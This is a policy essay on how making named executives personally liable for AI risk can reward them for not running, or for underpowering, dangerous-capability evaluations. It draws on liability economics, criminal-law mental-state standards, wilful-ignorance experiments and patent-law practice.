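# Named accountable executives and the incentive not to learn about AI risks

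## What it means to make one executive answer for AI risk

An accountable executive is a named senior person who must answer personally to a regulator, court or board for a defined area of risk. UK banks have had such executives since March 2016, and some lawmakers, investors and AI companies now want them for AI. This creates a problem because the executive who is accountable for a risk usually also decides how hard the company looks for it.

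Suppose one officer must approve the release of a company's new model. A member of the safety team suspects that the model could break into a corporate network from start to finish without human help, and proposes a test that would take three weeks and a lot of computing power. If the test finds nothing, the launch will have been delayed for no visible gain. If it finds the capability, the officer must delay the launch further, add safeguards, or release the model anyway with a dated report on file. If nobody runs the test, the launch goes ahead on time, and the officer can later say truthfully that nobody knew. Does personal responsibility make the officer more or less likely to order the test?

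Who answers for AI risk has become a practical question, because enforcing safety through legal liability requires holding somebody liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described how the Trump administration had embraced this approach.

### Why name one person, and why it might backfire

People want to hold a named individual accountable partly because they suspect that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, or "just another line item", as Tsetis (2026) put it in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. A penalty that looks enormous to a regulator can be a small fraction of a company's turnover, and the people who made the decision that led to it do not pay it.

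Shared responsibility is also easy to disown. One team trains the model, another tests it, a different company builds a product on it, and a customer uses that product. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) describes how blame is hard to assign because supply chains are layered in this way and AI systems are hard to predict. Naming one executive in a document at least settles in advance whom to ask.

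The worry about backfiring concerns a different document, the test report. If the officer receives it in March and somebody uses the model in an attack in June, the other side's lawyers will want to see it first. US company law already has a mild version of this problem. Petrin explains that courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, rarely hold directors and officers liable for poor oversight unless they "utterly" failed to set up controls or "consciously" failed to monitor them. But directors and officers may not ignore a red flag once they have seen it. A manager who has controls in place and has seen no red flags therefore faces little risk of liability, and each warning increases that risk.

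However, Delaware courts have grown more open to such claims where the risk is central to the business, as the behaviour of its models surely is for an AI developer. Some red flags also come from outside the company, and managers cannot decline to receive them. Petrin's *Corporate Accountability for AI* gives the example of successful lawsuits over AI harms. But an officer can prevent red flags that would come from the company's voluntary tests by not running them. Strategic ignorance means avoiding information because having it would have unwelcome consequences, such as blame or a duty to act.

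### What the officer would be ordering

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. In a typical cyber test, evaluators give the model tools and a target system, ask it to break in, and count how often it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a practice network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Many developers have a frontier safety framework, a written policy that sets out which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold.

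If the model succeeds at a task, the officer learns that it has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, quotes one that lists these methods of elicitation: fine-tuning (extra training on the skill in question), better prompts, several AI agents working together, and whichever tools raise performance most. That policy also ties the effort to the resources of likely attackers. It scored 75% on elicitation, and lost marks partly because it did not specify those resources.

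One easily measured kind of testing effort is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that a model may read and write during a task. Testers usually cap this number. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how scores changed when the cap was raised. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and none completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. The paper also estimates the longest tasks, measured in skilled human working time, that the strongest models could complete 80% of the time. These were roughly 2 hours long with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours long with a cap of 50 million.

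*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind that work, covers up to 12 models and seven sets of tasks. It found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a cap that was adequate for last year's model can increasingly understate what this year's can do. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple, so even the higher scores are a lower bound on the models' abilities. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a separate study with the security company Irregular, also found that evaluators need large budgets to understand recent models' hacking abilities. On a set of medical questions, however, every model's scores levelled off within its usual budget.

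Tokens are only one part of elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites the evaluation group METR's finding that on some tasks elicitation mattered much more than the model version. On this view, a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

An officer who would rather not know about a risk can therefore approve a smaller test instead of cancelling it. Suppose the company's framework sets its threshold at attacks that would take a skilled human a full working day. By AISI's figures, the strongest models would fall short of that threshold with a budget of 2.5 million tokens but reach it with 50 million. The officer can approve the smaller budget, receive an accurate report that the model did not reach the threshold, and release the model. Outsiders would find it hard to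 tell whether the officer was avoiding the result or had an innocent reason to limit the test, since computing power costs money and competitors are launching too.

### What the officer must have known

Whether a weak test protects the officer depends on what a court has to find about the officer's state of mind. Lawyers rank the possibilities from the most blameworthy state of mind down to none. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have borrowed from, contains a standard version of this ranking. The table applies it to the officer above, after an outsider has used the model to attack a hospital.

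| Basis of liability | What a court must find | When it would reach the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person's conscious aim was the harmful act or result | Hardly ever, since the officer wanted a product launch |
| Actual knowledge | The person was aware of the relevant fact, or practically certain that the harm would follow | After reading a report that the model can carry out such attacks, if the offence turns on that fact |
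| Recklessness | The person was conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregarded it | If the officer recognised the danger and released the model regardless |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of the risk | If a reasonable officer would have ordered a proper test |
| Strict liability | The harm happened, and the law makes this person responsible for it | Always, however careful the testing |

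Constructive knowledge is closest to negligence. Courts treat a person as knowing what a reasonable person in that position would have found out. Criminal negligence under the Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, while an ordinary civil claim usually requires only a failure to take reasonable care.

The distinction between recklessness and negligence matters most for the officer's incentives. Intent, knowledge and recklessness all depend on what was in the officer's mind, and the Code makes ignorance a defence whenever it rules out the required mental state. An officer who never noticed a risk cannot have consciously disregarded it, but under a negligence rule, failing to notice can itself be the fault. Where a criminal statute does not specify the mental state for some element of an offence, the Code requires prosecutors to prove at least recklessness, so legislators who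 want to reach the officer who should have known have to write that into the statute.

The officer in the example has already heard a colleague's suspicion, and the doctrine of wilful blindness covers some people who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a "high probability" that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. A half-hearted test that the model fails can give the officer that belief, so the officer could be safer under this rule with a weak test than with no test.

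A negligence standard does not completely remove the incentive to avoid learning about risks either. The Code judges a person's failure to see a risk partly by "the circumstances known to him", so an officer who has received more warnings has less excuse for missing the risk.

### Being named and being liable

Arguments about accountability often conflate whether someone is named as responsible for a risk, whether that person can be legally penalized, and whether the penalty depends on what the person knew. An executive can be named without facing any legal penalty, or can face one that applies regardless of what they knew.

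A company can publicly appoint a head of AI safety without exposing that person to any new legal liability. A promise of top-level oversight doesn't create liability by itself either. The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump at the end of September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Liability can also exist without a special appointment. Delaware's oversight duties bind directors and officers because of the posts they hold. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

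Current proposals also differ over how much knowledge matters. In September 2026 senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This standard of conduct is close to negligence and applies to companies. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether executives would add stronger safeguards if they faced prosecution whenever an autonomous system they created broke the law. Taken literally, that rule would mean ignorance was no defense. The UK banking regime combines a named manager with a test of whether that manager took reasonable steps.

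The legal incentive to avoid information comes mainly from making liability depend on knowledge. Naming an accountable executive does not create that incentive but can strengthen it, because everyone in the company then learns whose knowledge will affect liability.

Petrin would move away from personal fault altogether. AI can cause harm when no human had the knowledge or intent that some liability rules require, which leaves a gap. Petrin thinks such gaps are rare, because most harms trace back to failures in design, testing or supervision, and doubts that strict liability for all AI would be justified. Petrin instead proposes that the company itself have a duty to use AI safely, with managers answering mostly for the systems and controls they put in place.

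### A proposal from an AI investor

By contrast, Giorgos Tsetis calls for people who run AI companies to be personally liable, in a commentary Fortune published on 17 October 2026. Tsetis cofounded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. His proposal would therefore expose executives of companies in which he has a stake. That counts somewhat in its favour, although a rule aimed at knowing misconduct is also one of the gentler ones those executives could face.

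Tsetis mainly wants to hold liable leaders who "know their systems pose serious risks" and release them anyway, not to punish executives for every failure, and leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. Tsetis also includes leaders who underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. In the Code's terms, going ahead despite a known risk is closer to recklessness than to knowledge, but both require the leader to have been aware of something. Leaders also can't ignore a warning nobody gave or hide a problem nobody found. Only the underfunding case clearly covers a leader who arranged never to learn about the risks.

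Yet the same commentary confidently claims that "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't on the list", meaning a safety checklist. On this account, leaders with something to lose push their teams to look for risks nobody has specified, and make sure they hear about problems early, before anyone in between can play them down.

The evidence is what one founder, Tsetis, recalls about Nutrafol, a company that did well. The legal background was also different. US food and drug law, which covers supplements, lets prosecutors convict a responsible officer of a misdemeanour without proving that the officer knew of the violation, as the Supreme Court confirmed in United States v. Park in 1975. Not knowing gives a supplement executive little legal protection, so the executive has an incentive to worry about what is missing from the checklist. An AI rule based on what leaders "know" would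 remove that incentive.

If Tsetis is right about behaviour, executives with personal exposure will order more tests, pay for larger test budgets, and want bad news early and in writing. But if knowing about risks gets these executives into trouble, and they respond to that, they will keep tests at the standard cap and hear warnings by word of mouth, and their staff will learn what not to report to them. Both predictions could hold, under different rules or for different executives.

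## When liability rewards looking and when it rewards not looking

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) models somebody who does not know how dangerous an activity is and can pay to find out. It assumes, as economists who study accident law usually do, that people do whatever costs them least. Under strict liability, that person finds out whenever it is worth doing. Under negligence, whether they find out depends on whether courts judge people's care by what they knew or by what they should have found out.

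### How courts can judge someone who did not know

Under strict liability, a person who runs a risky activity pays for investigating it, for precautions, and for any harm that still happens. Those are society's costs too, so information about the risk is worth as much to that person as it is to society as a whole. Staying ignorant doesn't reduce their liability, because they pay for the harm whether or not they knew about the risk.

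A negligence standard depends on an assumption about what people knew. In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) restate Shavell's results for several versions of the standard and add insurance, which Shavell left out.

| Rule | How the court judges the person | Incentive to find out, without insurance | Incentive once ordinary insurance is available |
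|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | They pay for any harm they cause | About right | Can disappear |
| Negligence that includes failing to find out | Staying uninformed is itself negligent, whatever precautions they took | About right | Can disappear |
| Negligence, judged by what was worth finding out | Against someone who had learned whatever was worth the cost of learning | About right | Survives |
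| Negligence, judged by full knowledge | Against someone who knew the risk, even if finding out cost more than it was worth | Too strong | Can disappear |
| Negligence, judged by actual knowledge | Against someone who knew only what they knew | Too weak | Can disappear, insured or not |

Judging people by what they actually know weakens their incentive to learn about risks, because the standard of care rises with what they learn. Someone who knows nothing only has to take precautions suited to an average risk, while someone who has discovered a serious danger has to take expensive ones. If both meet their standard, neither pays for the harm. The incentive doesn't always vanish, because learning might also show that the risk is small and save money on precautions. But people deciding whether to learn don't count the benefit to potential victims, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a person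 may turn down information even when it is free.

Judging people as if they had full knowledge of the risk has the opposite fault, because it encourages too much investigation. Those who investigate and then take proper precautions are not liable for any harm that still occurs, so investigating is worth more to them than to society. For dangerous AI capabilities, too much testing seems better than too little.

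The versions of negligence that work in theory are hard for courts to apply, because courts have to decide what a competent investigation would have involved and whether the defendant carried one out. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that a court cannot include in the standard any part of a person's conduct that it cannot observe, although strict liability would still give the person a reason to get that part right. A judge can see that a dangerous-capability evaluation took place, but will struggle to say whether the prompts were any good or the token cap was high enough.

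Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, describes a related problem with research into product safety. A firm may decline to explore a safer design if it thinks courts will never learn it had the chance, and starting to explore the design could supply "the very evidence" that the chance existed. Similarly, an officer who merely asks what a three-week test would cost creates a record that such a test was possible.

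### One officer and one test

A small model with a single officer shows how much these differences matter. The officer can order a test, which takes *c* in effort and delay. The AI model is dangerous with probability *p*. If the officer releases a dangerous model unfixed, it causes serious harm with probability *h*. The officer loses *d* by fixing it, perhaps through a missed launch and a smaller bonus. If harm happens, the officer's personal penalty is *K* if they knew about the danger and *U* if they did not. For simplicity, the test is always right and the fix always works.

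An officer who doesn't test pays only if the model turns out to be dangerous and causes harm:

*Cost of not testing = p × h × U*

An officer who does test pays for the test and, if it finds a danger, chooses the cheaper of fixing the model and releasing it anyway:

*Cost of testing = c + p × min(d, h × K)*

Let *c* = 0.1, *p* = 0.1, *h* = 0.5, *d* = 2 and *K* = 10. I invented these numbers to show how the choice changes with the rule. The units don't matter, but it may help to think of them as months of the officer's pay.

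| Rule | Penalty if the officer did not know (*U*) | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Does the officer test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Liability only for what the officer knew | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | No |
| Courts treat ignorance as knowledge half the time | 5 on average | 0.25 | 0.3 | No |
| Strict liability, but the officer can lose at most 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | No |

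When liability depends entirely on knowledge, a harsher penalty doesn't give the officer a reason to test. Whether *K* is 10 or 10,000, the officer expects to pay 0.3 by testing and nothing by not testing. Making the test free doesn't help either, because the officer would still have a one-in-ten chance of having to pay for a fix, an expected cost of 0.2. Penalties for knowingly releasing a dangerous system, like those Tsetis proposes, could make an officer fix a danger that somebody has already found, but not look for one.

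Under knowledge-only liability, the more likely a test is to find something, the more reason the officer has to avoid it. Suppose a colleague's warning raises the chance that the model is dangerous from one in ten to one in two. Under strict liability, the officer now has a strong reason to test, since not testing costs 2.5 and testing costs 1.1. Under knowledge-only liability, not testing still costs nothing, while the cost of testing has risen from 0.3 to 1.1.

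Courts can reduce this problem by sometimes treating an ignorant officer as if they had known, through the doctrines of wilful blindness or constructive knowledge. If courts do this with probability *w*, the officer's expected loss from not testing is 0.5 × *w*, and the officer tests only when *w* is above 0.6. Holding half of the officers who chose not to look liable would therefore not change this officer's behaviour. The threshold falls as suspicion grows, to 0.44 if the model has a 50% chance of being dangerous.

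Now suppose the officer can also choose a weak test that costs only 0.02 but detects just one dangerous model in five. Suppose too that courts treat an officer as having known of the danger 70% of the time if they ran no test, but only 20% of the time if they hold an honest report that found nothing. Running no test costs 0.35, the proper test costs 0.3, and the weak test costs 0.14, so the officer picks the weak test. Under strict liability, the officer would pay for every danger the weak test missed, which would raise its cost to 0.46, and they would pick the proper test instead. A rule based on the officer's state of mind may therefore only give them a reason to have a test on file, while strict liability gives them a reason to care whether the test is good.

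Judging people by what they knew works better than the model suggests in one important case, when the possible harm is so large that a careful person would add safeguards to any untested AI model without waiting for proof of danger. With these numbers, that happens once the harm exceeds 40, in the same units as the officer's costs. A court could then find an officer negligent for releasing an untested AI model without the safeguards, even if the officer knew nothing specific about it. Meeting the standard would cost the officer 2 without a test and 0.3 on average with one, so the officer would test in the hope of showing that the safeguards were unnecessary. This depends on courts accepting that untested AI models call for precautions, which is a lot to ask when the technology is new.

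### The limit on what one person can lose

Strict liability fails in the last row of the table because the officer can lose only 3. That officer would not fix even a known danger, since the fix costs 2 and releasing the model without it carries an expected penalty of 1.5. With these numbers, an officer fixes known dangers once they have more than 4 to lose, but looks for unknown ones only once they have more than 6 to lose. An officer with between 4 and 6 to lose would fix a danger if somebody else gave them the test results revealing it.

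People who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause treat anything beyond their assets as if it cost them nothing, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (2002) notes that this particularly weakens the incentive to guard against very large losses, and gives the example of a nuclear plant's owner deciding whether to add a concrete shell that would only matter in a catastrophe. Dangerous-capability evaluations are similar because their main purpose is to prevent rare and very expensive events, and no executive's savings would cover the cost of a serious attack on a hospital network.

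One answer is to make the company liable as well. Shavell observes that employees usually have far too little money to pay for the harm they can cause, while the firm has more money and considerable control over what they do. A company that expects to pay can tell the officer to run the test and check that it happened. If it can't see how carefully the officer works, it can still demote or dismiss them after a bad outcome, but that threat, like personal liability, is limited by how much the officer has to lose. An officer who expects to find another well-paid job within three months has little to fear from dismissal. The company may also be unable to pay for a large enough disaster.

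Another answer is criminal punishment, which allows much heavier penalties because people with little money can still be imprisoned. But criminal law usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind, so the penalties large enough to frighten a wealthy executive also tend to give the executive a reason not to know about the risks.

Liability insurance further reduces the most an officer can lose. If an insurer would pay 8 of the officer's 10, the officer would lose only 2, and not testing would have an expected cost of 0.1, compared with 0.2 for testing. An insurer that could see whether officers tested could charge more to those who did not, which would restore the incentive to test.

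Bajtelsmit and Thistle identify a subtler way that insurance can discourage people from learning about a danger, even when insurers can observe precautions and price them correctly. An uninsured person who dislikes risk has a reason to learn about a danger, because they would otherwise face it unprepared. With insurance, people who don't know their own risk can pay a premium based on the average. If they find out first, they might turn out to be cheap or expensive to insure. If they dislike that uncertainty more than they value choosing the right precautions, they will buy the insurance and stay ignorant. Under strict liability, a better policy can solve this by charging everyone the same premium and refunding the extra cost of precautions to anyone who discovers a danger and deals with it.

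How far this applies to a named executive is unclear. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research by Black, Cheffins and Klausner, who found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors (board members who do not work for the company) paid anything from their own pockets. That suggests some people who are formally liable can have almost no money at stake. But executives are closer to the decisions than outside directors are, and insurance can't protect them from prison or a ban from the industry.

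### What the model leaves out

Real officers also have consciences. An officer who would feel terrible about a hospital attack, whether or not they had seen it coming, faces something like strict liability, and if that guilt would be strong enough, they will test under any legal rule. But an officer may feel much worse about ignoring a report than about never commissioning one, in which case their conscience gives them the same incentive not to test as the law does.

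Concern for reputation could also either encourage or discourage officers from looking for risks. Customers and journalists may blame the person in charge of a disaster without asking what that person knew. If they do, the officer has more to lose from ignorance than the legal penalty implies. But a leaked report that somebody ignored looks much worse in the press than a test that nobody ran.

The model's biggest omission is probably the commercial value of knowing. A company that tests an AI model's hacking ability may learn how to sell it to security teams, reassure a large customer, or avoid an embarrassing recall. Adding any benefit worth more than 0.3 to the officer would make them test in the liability model, even with no liability for ignorance. This helps explain why a company might run many capability tests without any law requiring them, but commercial value is a much weaker incentive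 for tests whose only likely result is a reason to delay.

Finally, the model's officer starts out knowing nothing, whereas staff at an AI company may already know what the officer would rather not learn. The officer cannot rely on them to stay quiet, because engineers write messages, change jobs and give evidence. Each person who knows makes it harder for the officer to claim ignorance later, which raises *w*. It also gives the officer a reason to discourage staff from writing things down, which the model has no variable for.

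### When the company must publish what it finds

If the law requires companies to disclose what they learn about their products, a bad result reduces their sales as well as exposing the officer to a penalty. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) considers firms that can pay to learn how risky their products are, and compares a rule that makes them disclose what they find with one that lets them withhold it.

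Under voluntary disclosure, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones, so customers are suspicious when a firm publishes nothing. But they can't tell whether it is withholding a bad result or never tested, so they treat both kinds of firm the same way. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm with a bad result must publish it, and customers assume that a firm with no published results never tested. Testing therefore becomes less attractive, because a bad result hurts the firm more than it did under voluntary disclosure and having no results hurts it less.

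Suppose a firm earns 10 if its product is known to be safe and 4 if it is known to be dangerous, and each is equally likely. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm with no results earns 6.5 and a firm that tests earns 7 on average, so the firm would pay up to 0.5 for a test. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that reports no results earns 6. A firm that tests earns 10 or 6, because it can withhold a bad result. That averages 8, so the firm would pay up to 2. The firm would therefore run a test that costs 1 only under voluntary disclosure.

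Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of whatever information exists, while voluntary disclosure produces more of it. Some testing continues under mandatory disclosure, since good news is still worth having. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers gather too much information when they can choose what to reveal, and favoured mandatory disclosure for them.

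The result also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule that works perfectly, firms take due care and never pay, so customers still bear the risk and the drop in testing remains. Under strict liability, customers expect full compensation and stop caring about the risk, so the disclosure rule does not affect testing. This conclusion fits AI poorly. The hospital in the earlier example was not the AI company's customer, and it may never collect full compensation. The company might lose sales after publishing an alarming result, but it might also attract a few customers who want the alarming capability.

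If the government could perfectly control how much firms test, it could solve the problem by requiring them to test and to publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this. They point out that US rules made bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A rule that requires an AI developer to run a cyber evaluation without specifying how much effort to put into it would leave a similar gap.

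### When looking makes a penalty more likely

Shavell's favourable result for strict liability assumes that whoever causes harm pays for it, but often nobody finds out who was responsible. If investigators could trace only half of AI-assisted attacks to the model involved, the officer's expected liability for not testing under this rule would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and they would stop testing. With these numbers, investigators need to trace at least 60% of attacks for strict liability to give the officer a reason to test.

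The problem grows when a company's own search leads the authorities to it. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) examines this for crimes by employees. US firms were traditionally liable for crimes their employees committed at work, even if the firm had tried to prevent the crimes and reported them afterwards. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) explains that a firm's efforts to detect such crimes can deter employees, but also raise the chance that the government will punish the firm for the crimes that still occur.

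Suppose a firm's employees commit ten violations a year, the government discovers one in ten, and each discovery costs the firm 100, so the firm expects to pay 100 a year. It then sets up a good monitoring programme and reports what it finds. Violations fall to six, but the government now learns of about half of them, so the firm's expected penalties triple to 300. Even ignoring the cost of running the programme, it would save the firm money only if the penalty per discovered violation fell by more than two-thirds for firms that monitor and report.

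Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, separate prevention, which makes wrongdoing harder or less rewarding, from policing, which makes its discovery more likely. Strict liability encourages prevention because fewer violations mean fewer penalties, but it can discourage policing. An AI company has a reason to build software that stops staff from releasing a model before the required tests are complete, but less reason to audit last year's releases to see whether anybody skipped the tests.

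The officer faces both of these incentives. A test before release can be worth it to the officer, who can still fix the model and avoid the harm. After release, some of the harm may already have happened. If the officer orders a search of the logs and finds that an attacker used the model in March, no fix will undo the attack, and the search results may be the only evidence connecting it to the company. The search could still prevent another attack, which is a good reason to do it, but the officer who has to order it may also have approved the release.

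## Evidence that people and companies avoid costly knowledge

In experiments, many people avoid information that is free and carries no legal risk, because having it would make a selfish choice harder to excuse. The liability models leave out this motive, since they assume that an officer weighs only penalties and costs. Deliberate avoidance is harder to show in companies, because they have ordinary reasons not to run a test, and a test that nobody ran leaves little evidence.

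### Students who would rather not look

Most of the experiments copy one by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in which a student decided how much they and a stranger would receive. Option A paid the student $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid each $5. When students could see all the amounts, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more.

Other students could see only their own payments. They knew there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, which would make A better for both of them. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not click. Among students for whom A left the stranger with $1, only 37% chose B.

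*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) tested whether students avoid the information simply because clicking is a nuisance. Each student had to open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the stranger's payments, so looking took no more time or effort than not looking. The experimenters also handled the money so that even they could not know who had chosen what. Students still avoided the information.

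| Result | Dana, Weber and Kuang | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the fair option when they could see everything | 74% | 78% |
| Did not look when they had the choice | 44% | 53% |
| Chose the fair option when they had that choice and A would hurt the stranger | 37% | 22% |
| Chose the fair option after looking and seeing that A would hurt the stranger | 75% | 40% |

In the original experiment, students who looked and found a conflict were as generous as students who had the information from the start. The fall in generosity came from those who did not look. Many of them would probably have chosen B if somebody had shown them the amounts, so selfish people are not the only ones who avoid information. Larson and Capra's results fit this less well, since most of their students who looked and found a conflict took the extra dollar anyway. But only 27 students made decisions in their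 experiment, and just a handful of those looked and found a conflict.

Later studies have found the same behaviour in much larger samples. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people had this choice than when they simply received the information, which is less than half the fall in the original experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) looked at 14 studies and found that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%.

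Circumstances explain some of this variation. People look more often when information is cheap and acting fairly costs them little, and less often under time pressure. They also look more often when they must actively choose whether to look than when they stay ignorant by default. All these conditions discourage an officer from ordering a dangerous-capability evaluation. The test is expensive, a bad result could prevent the launch, the deadline is close, and nobody runs the test unless somebody orders it.

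Other variation is harder to explain. Grossman and Hua report studies in Norway, and others involving donations or trust, that found no effect. Some people who don't click may just be inattentive, and an observer can't easily tell them from people looking for an excuse.

It is also unclear why people avoid information. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers never turned the original idea into a precise theory, and separates three possible motives: fear of looking bad to others, a belief that selfishness is more acceptable when its effects are uncertain, and a wish to avoid feeling guilty. Secrecy should have weakened the first motive in Larson and Capra's experiment, but about half of their students still did not look. An executive might therefore avoid a test result even if no court or journalist would ever see it.

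### How much blame ignorance avoids

Bartling, Engl and Weber (2013), in *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?*, added an observer who saw the decision and the resulting payments and could then punish the decider. When the outcome was fair, observers punished people more if they had not looked than if they had, so they clearly disapproved of not looking. But when the outcome was unfair, they punished people less if they had not looked than if they had looked and gone ahead anyway.

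A company officer may benefit more from not looking than the participants in the experiment did. The observers in the experiment always learned who had not looked, but few people ask about a missing test after a successful launch. An officer who skipped a test would get the lighter punishment for ignorance if a disaster followed, and would usually escape punishment if none did.

In studies reviewed in *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025), people blamed the wilfully ignorant less than those who knew what they were doing, but more than those who were ignorant by accident. The extra blame arises partly because people suspect that someone who avoids information already has a rough idea of what it would show, and would have acted the same way with it. In a study of a chief executive who launched a harmful product, participants thought the executive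 more likely to have launched it even with full knowledge if the executive had chosen not to find out.

People were more forgiving of ignorance when finding out would have been expensive. An officer who can point to a three-week delay and a large computing bill may therefore get some sympathy from a jury or the public, even if the bill had little to do with the decision not to find out.

### From students to executives

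The experiments show that people sometimes avoid information to keep an excuse, but they don't show how often executives do so, because executives face different incentives. A student deciding about a dollar faces no career risk, owes the stranger no professional duty, and will probably never hear about the experiment again. Career risk, professional duty, and the prospect of hearing about the decision later all give an executive reasons to look, and the possible victims may number in the thousands. But the executive also has far more to lose by acting on bad news, and may have a specialist's warning that bad news is likely.

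Epperson and Gerster's *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* offers modest evidence from outside the laboratory, since it studied meat eating in university canteens as well as in one. Avoiding information about farming practices led people to eat more meat from intensive farms. Those who preferred to avoid the information responded especially strongly when they received it, but returned to their old habits within two weeks. If executives are similar, an alarming test result might do the most good just before a decision, and much less in an annual report.

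Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein note in *Information Avoidance* that managers often avoid hearing arguments against decisions they have provisionally made. An officer who has promised investors a launch date has made such a decision. However, avoiding these arguments may be stubbornness rather than strategic ignorance.

Executives also rely on staff for information. *Shooting the Messenger?* (Shalvi, Soraperra and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which advisers knew that a decision would harm other people and competed to advise the person making it. The advisers withheld about a quarter of this information. The paper attributes this to their own preferences in the ethical dilemma, not to strategy. An executive who sincerely wants bad news may therefore still not get all of it, and punishing the executive would not directly fix that.

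### Engineers who must not read patents

Patent law is the clearest example of companies avoiding knowledge, because outsiders can see both the rule and how company policies respond to it. A US judge can award up to three times the usual damages against a company that infringes a patent wilfully, so a $10 million award could become $30 million. A company that had never heard of the patent would usually owe only the $10 million. If a company expects to infringe some patents whatever it does, it can save money by telling its engineers not to read any.

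Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri wrote in *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (2003) that "ignorance is bliss" for a company that may be infringing a patent, as quoted by Stanford Law School.

The Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* made a company's knowledge matter more in patent cases. Companies could previously avoid higher damages if their lawyers presented a reasonable defence at trial, even one that nobody at the company had thought of when it copied the invention. The court told judges to look instead at what the infringer knew at the time. Some organisations then banned staff from reviewing other people's patents, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Willful Blindness and Enhanced Damages*. A company can also protect itself by getting a lawyer's opinion on a particular patent, but only if it knows the patent exists.

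Judges have disagreed about whether these bans count as wilful blindness. In *VLSI Technology LLC v. Intel Corporation* (2020), VLSI alleged that Intel forbade its employees to read other people's patents, and that employees had admitted the purpose was to avoid triple damages. The federal court in Delaware held that even if this was true, a general policy covering thousands of patents did not show that Intel believed it was probably infringing the two patents in the case. In *Motiva Patents v. HTC* (2019), a Texas judge allowed a claim based on a similar policy to go ahead. But the plaintiff dropped the case just after the ruling, according to RPX's *Gilstrap Seeks to Avoid a "Legal Quagmire"* (2019), so it never led to a finding that HTC had acted wilfully.

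Companies can still face higher damages for willful patent infringement. In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an increased award against an electronics manufacturer (Mealey's, *Willful Infringement, Enhanced Damages Affirmed In Current Converter Patent Fight*, 2026).

The bans may not keep many engineers ignorant of patents. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a Stanford law professor, found that 37% of researchers in electronics and software said someone had told them not to read patents. But in *Who reads patents?* (2017), she concluded that worries about higher damages deterred few researchers across all fields. Her earlier survey of 211 nanotechnology researchers, summarised by IPWatchdog (2013), found that 64% had read patents and that only three respondents might be avoiding them because of concerns about wilful infringement. Researchers may not want to admit to a policy that their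 lawyers would rather keep quiet, but that seems unlikely to explain such a small number.

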